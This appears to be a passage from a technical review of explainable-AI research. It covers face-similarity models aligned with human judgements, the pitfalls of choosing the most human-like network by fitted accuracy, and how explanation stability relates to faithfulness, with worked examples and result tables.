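The training data came from 480 triplets, each with a photograph of a face and two edited versions of it. For each triplet, 78 people chose the version that looked more like the original overall. Another 611 people made the same choice while considering a single attribute. Huang and colleagues first trained the attribute estimates on the single-attribute answers, then froze them and trained the curves on the overall answers.

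AlignFace agreed with people on 87.0% of the test triplets. It significantly outperformed older measures such as LPIPS, but its leads of 7 to 8 points over DreamSim, CLIP and FLIP (a version of CLIP for faces) were not significant. The published differences fit scores of 53 out of 61 for AlignFace and 61 out of 76 for DreamSim, which suggests that the two weren't scored on exactly the same triplets. Huang and colleagues also excluded the hardest cases, the triplets on which people were split.

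The more unusual test compares how attributes affect the model's similarity judgements with how they affect people's. The researchers fitted curves like AlignFace's to the human choices, to show how much each attribute swayed people, and compared the two sets. For the attributes they selected for display, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. When an ordinary neural network replaced the curves, it predicted people's choices about as well but got the effects of some attributes wrong. For example, its curve for cheek shape implied that faces look more alike as their cheeks become more different.

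However, the correlation is high partly because AlignFace's curves can't fall, and two rising curves tend to correlate strongly. Between −1 and 1, for example, x and x³ have a correlation of 0.92. Correlation also ignores scale, so a curve could have the right shape while giving its attribute far too much weight.

The attribute names seem mostly accurate. When the researchers edited one attribute at a time, AlignFace's estimates closely followed physical measurements of the face, with correlations from 0.84 for mouth size to 0.99 for lip thickness. But as in SENN, a user can't see how the network arrived at those estimates.

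People's reasons also varied with whose face they were judging. White and Asian participants relied more on hair length and facial proportions when judging faces from their own group, and more on skin colour when judging faces from the other group, so a single set of "human" attributions would be somewhat wrong for both.

### The same images in a different context

Tversky's objection that similarity depends on context applies to all these models too. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The dog may seem the odd one out when the three are seen on their own, because the others are vehicles, but the canoe seems the odd one out when they are seen next to a picture of a deer.

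The study used data in which people had picked, from eight images, the two most similar to a reference image. It turned each choice into triplets made up of the two picked images and one unpicked image, with the unpicked image as the odd one out and the reference image as the context. In the proposed model, the similarity of images i and j in context c is xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, where A_c is a matrix computed from the context image. The matrix can give more weight to animal features when the context image shows a deer and to vehicle features when it shows a bus.

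Even AligNet models were right only 57% to 58% of the time. A fixed linear map raised this by one to three points, and letting the similarities depend on the context added another nine. The ordinary versions of the same networks gained seven to ten points from context.

The way the study built its triplets probably exaggerates the effect. The odd one out is by construction the image that a person found less similar to the context image, so a model can often find it by comparing each image with the context image. The formula allows this because, if A_c is x_c x_cᵀ, the similarity becomes (xᵢ·x_c)(xⱼ·x_c), which is high for the two images most like the context image, without any change in which features matter.

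Explanations also depend on context, because each is given in answer to a particular question. A picture of a dog is a good match for the horse-drawn cart if the question is whether the picture contains an animal, but a poor one if it is whether the picture shows a vehicle. A network with fixed distances would select the same example for both questions.

### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

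Researchers often fit a linear map to each of several networks, then call the network that best predicts people's judgements the most human-like. Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure identifies the right network when that network is known. They fitted 20 networks to the THINGS judgements and used each fitted network to generate artificial judgements with as much random variation as people show. For each set of artificial judgements, they fitted all 20 networks again from scratch and checked whether the network that had generated the judgements predicted them best.

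With 4.2 million triplets, the comparison correctly identified the network that had generated the answers less than 80% of the time. With about 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, the rate was below 50%, though guessing would give 5%. The errors were systematic, and one CLIP model was often chosen as the best match for answers that another network had generated. Giving every network's map the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Errors were more common when the fit had to change the generating network's arrangement of the images a lot, which suggests that the map was hiding real differences between the networks.

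A less flexible map makes the networks easier to tell apart, but they then predict human judgements less well. With the most flexible map, several networks came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Avitan and Golan studied only this one task, and their result doesn't count against using gLocal or AligNet to improve a network. But it does mean that a high odd-one-out score proves less. The CLIP models in the gLocal experiments scored between 47% and 53% before fitting and all scored near 60% after it, so the final score mainly reflects the fitting. Two networks with the same score may still recognise a dog by quite different features, and an explanation of one would then be wrong about the other.

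## Whether a more stable explanation is still a true one

If two inputs are similar and the model treats them alike, an explanation that describes how the model treats one should also fit the other. This is the case for stable explanations. But most stability measures check only that the inputs are close and that the model predicts the same class for both, so they can give an explanation a high score for staying the same even when the model treats the two inputs differently.

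### Neighbours that need different explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least $50,000 or owes at most $10,000. One applicant earns $49,900 and owes $10,200, so the smallest change that would get them the loan is earning $100 more. Another earns $49,800 and owes $10,100, so their smallest change is paying off $100 of debt. The two applicants are nearly identical, but their correct explanations differ, and neither would get the loan by making the other's change.

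Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, make the same argument with a sketch of three neighbouring points. Two of them get different explanations because they lie near different parts of the boundary between classes. The third gets a different one because the classifier itself behaves oddly there. Neither difference is due to a flaw in the explainer. They also note that an explainer that gives every input the same explanation, however wrong, is perfectly stable. A program that answered "income" for every loan applicant would be an example. They conclude that stability still lacks a proper definition.

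*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition that requires similar explanations only when the inputs differ slightly in unimportant features. Under this definition, the two loan explanations could differ, since income and debt both affect the bank model's decision. But the definition is hard to apply, because people use explanations to find out which features are unimportant.

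It is also unclear when two explanations count as alike. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that the distances researchers normally use to assess stability don't match human perception, so they instead measure whether the top k features stay the same.

### Measuring stability against the model's behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. Since a network's representations can change a lot while its prediction stays the same, as in their circles example, they compare the change in the explanation with changes inside the model:

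max over x′ of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max(D, ε)

The numerator divides by E(x) feature by feature, so it is a percentage change. The maximum covers only neighbours x′ with the same predicted class as x. The small number ε prevents division by zero. D has three versions.

| Measure | D |
| --- | --- |
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the network's representation |
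| Relative output stability | Change in the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities |

Despite the names, higher values mean less stability. If an attribution changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the numerator is 1.12. Relative representation stability is then 112 if the representation changes by 1%, but only 2.2 if it changes by 50%.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven ways of assigning scores, including random scores as a control, on data about credit, bail and income. They explained 100 test cases per dataset and 50 slightly altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable relative to representations and outputs, by 12.7% on average.

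These measures penalise an explanation only when it changes more than the model does, so an explainer that always produces the same explanation gets a perfect score of 0, even when the model changes. SmoothGrad's good result could mean that it ignores irrelevant fluctuations in the network, or that it averages away real differences.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a test by Wiegreffe and colleagues for models that produce an answer and a written explanation together. The researchers add increasing noise to the input and check whether the answer and the explanation become unstable at the same noise levels. An explanation fails if it stays the same once the answers begin to flip, or if it becomes unstable while the answers are still stable. Passing is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since an explanation could become unstable at the same noise levels as the answer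 and still be wrong.

A model's behaviour can also change while its output stays the same, as in the earlier max(x₁, x₂) example, where all the credit moves from one pixel to the other. The gradient would score as extremely unstable on relative output stability, even though it correctly shows which pixel the output depends on.

### A threshold the model needs

Suppose a model with one feature gives the probability of danger as sigmoid(50(x − 1)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The output rises from near 0 to near 1 around x = 1. The slope is 12.5 at x = 1 and about 0.002 at x = 1.2, so if we use the slope as the explanation, the feature seems to matter a lot at the first point and hardly at all at the second. Both explanations are correct, because raising x by 0.01 increases the output by 0.12 at the first point and by almost nothing at the second.

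For this pair of points, the stability ratio is 62, almost the same as the 64 for the straight line with a fine ripple. The ratio therefore can't be used to distinguish a threshold that is essential to the model from a ripple that did nothing useful.

Now suppose a stability penalty limits the slope to 1. The function sigmoid(4(x − 1)) meets this limit, with slopes of 1 and 0.86 at the two points, so the attributions barely differ and the ratio falls to 0.7. But the output at x = 1.2 also falls, from nearly 1 to 0.69. No other function within the limit could give a much higher output there, because one that equals 0.5 at x = 1 can reach at most 0.70 at x = 1.2.

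Accuracy would not reveal this drawback, because both functions cross 0.5 at x = 1 and so classify every input the same way. But if an alarm sounds only when the probability reaches 0.9, the original model triggers it at x = 1.04 and the smoother one at x = 1.55. The accuracy losses under worst-case training may therefore understate the drawbacks of stability in applications that use the probabilities.

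### Changing the model instead of the explanation

The smoother model performs worse, but its explanations are true because its slopes are in fact 1 and 0.86. The best reply to the claim that stable explanations must be unfaithful is that training can simplify the model's behaviour, which makes its explanations stable while they remain faithful.

Smoothing an explanation after training is different because it doesn't change the model. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) notes that faithfulness can be defined as how closely an explanation matches the input gradient. By that definition, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful and any smoothing makes it less so. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of explanations depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore already has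 robust explanations, whereas smoothing the explanations of a non-robust model may make them less faithful.

But matching the gradient at a single point is a narrow kind of faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure whether an attribution predicts the effect of larger changes. Their measure, infidelity, is the average over many changes I of

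(I · E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first part is the drop in output that the attribution predicts when I is subtracted from the input, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

In one example, the output depends only on feature a in some narrow strips and only on feature b in the strips between them. At the point (20, 11.9), the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, but raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a large area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and also predicts this increase correctly.

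Yeh and colleagues also proved that if an explanation changes much more than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. Instability can therefore count against an explanation, although stability is poor evidence that it is faithful. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. But robustness alone can't be enough, because an explainer that always gives the same answer is robust whatever the model does.

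Experiments on handwritten digits are consistent with this. SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23, where sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation under small changes to the input. It also reduced infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. As the researchers smoothed over larger areas, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose, so beyond a certain point more smoothing made the explanations less true.

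### Evidence that retraining keeps explanations true

Yeh and colleagues also compared an ordinary digit classifier with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training improved both measures for every explainer they tried, including these three.

| Explainer | Sensitivity: ordinary | Sensitivity: adversarial | Infidelity: ordinary | Infidelity: adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
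| Integrated Gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |

This supports the reply, but less strongly than it seems to from the numbers. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so if the adversarially trained network's outputs changed 2.6 times less, the gradient's infidelity would fall from 2.42 to 0.36 without any explanation becoming more accurate. The drop in sensitivity is uncertain too, because in the paper's main results the gradient's sensitivity for an ordinary digit network is 0.56, not 2.32.

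A more convincing experiment would test each network's explanations against that network's behaviour and divide the error by how much its outputs vary. It would also include explainers not used in training and check the predicted probabilities near thresholds that matter. Joo and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind, since insertion scores rose along with stability in their experiments, but this is only one measure.

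Using several measures is important because they can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines infidelity along with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency is how much the model's output falls when only the highlighted features are kept, so lower is better, while comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those features are removed, so higher is better.

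Suppose the output is 0.8 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2 × x₃ and all three features are 1. An explanation that highlights x₁ has a sufficiency of 0.2 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because x₂ keeps the maximum at 1 when x₁ is removed. An explanation that highlights x₃ has a sufficiency of 0.8 and a comprehensiveness of 0.2. Sufficiency favours the first explanation and comprehensiveness the second. Neither ranking is wrong, because sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the highlighted feature is kept, while comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when that feature is removed.

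### Newer ways to measure stability

*Rethinking Robustness*, from December 2025, tries to separate the explainer's instability from the model's. In one of its examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half the altered copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Because the model can treat similar-looking copies differently, the paper's method trains a separate image generator for each test image to produce lookalikes that the model assigns to the same class with a similar score. The proposed measure is the average distance between the attributions of the original and those of the lookalikes.

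To test the measure, the researchers trained an accurate network and a poor one on each of three image collections. Their measure ranked the explainers in the same order for both networks, while an older measure did not. For example, it put Integrated Gradients last for the accurate CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the poor one.

A constant ranking would be expected if the measure isolates the explainer, but it could also arise because the formula uses the raw distance between attributions, which favours explainers with small attribution scores whatever the network does. The limit on the class score is also loose. In the examples shown, it allows the score to differ by 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150.

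On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer but the least faithful. Integrated Gradients was less robust but more faithful. Faithfulness here means the correlation between the attributions of randomly chosen pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. This result seems to contradict Yeh and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad improves faithfulness, but the two papers define faithfulness and remove pixels differently.

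In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) study language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their Explanation Stability Score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of reviews with the same label. For BERT, the score on test reviews was 0.1097. When the researchers randomly replaced words with synonyms, the score fell to 0.0945 (p = 0.021).

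This is a strange measure of stability. Two positive reviews may share few words, with one praising the acting and the other the jokes, so their explanations should differ. The published procedure also compares the reworded reviews with each other rather than with their originals. The drop therefore doesn't show whether a review's explanation stays the same when the review is reworded.

Another model, RoBERTa, had the highest stability score, 0.1995, and the lowest fidelity. Masking the five words that its explanations ranked as most important lowered the model's confidence by only 0.25 percentage points, compared with 2 points for BERT. Its stable explanations may identify the wrong words, or the model may spread its evidence over so many words that no five matter much. Sakib and colleagues suspect a numerical problem.

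They plan to build the score into training but haven't yet. If they do, a network could get a perfect score by giving the same explanation for every positive review, the same problem the unchanging explainer has.

### Faithful, plausible and useful explanations

A faithful explanation may look wrong to people. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained networks to recognise clothing in pictures where a coloured square in the corner usually indicated the correct label. An ordinary network relied on the square, so a map that highlighted the square was faithful but implausible.

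They then trained networks with penalties that push attributions onto the clothing, and with other methods that use the same masks. Across their experiments, which also included misleading backgrounds and colour casts, the penalties on average raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points and accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but produced less plausible maps than the penalties did.

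Training can make explanations look right while the model works in some other way, as a combination of these methods shows. With the strongest square shortcut, the network came to rely more on the clothing and less on the square, and its maps moved onto the clothing. But the maps were less faithful when the researchers tested them by replacing pixels in order of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps changed more than the network's behaviour did, so they no longer showed how much the network still relied on the square.

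How useful an explanation is depends on what someone wants to know. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the animal and another on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say which half the network relied on, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
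| Gradient | 0.55 | 47 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53 |
| Attribution with the lowest infidelity | 0.00 | 88 |

The gradient correctly gives the slope for every pixel, but it didn't help people answer this question. The attribution in the last row did, partly because the researchers designed it to measure the effect of removing half of the picture. Similarly, the ExpO explanations helped people reach a target price because they predicted the effect of exactly the changes people could make.
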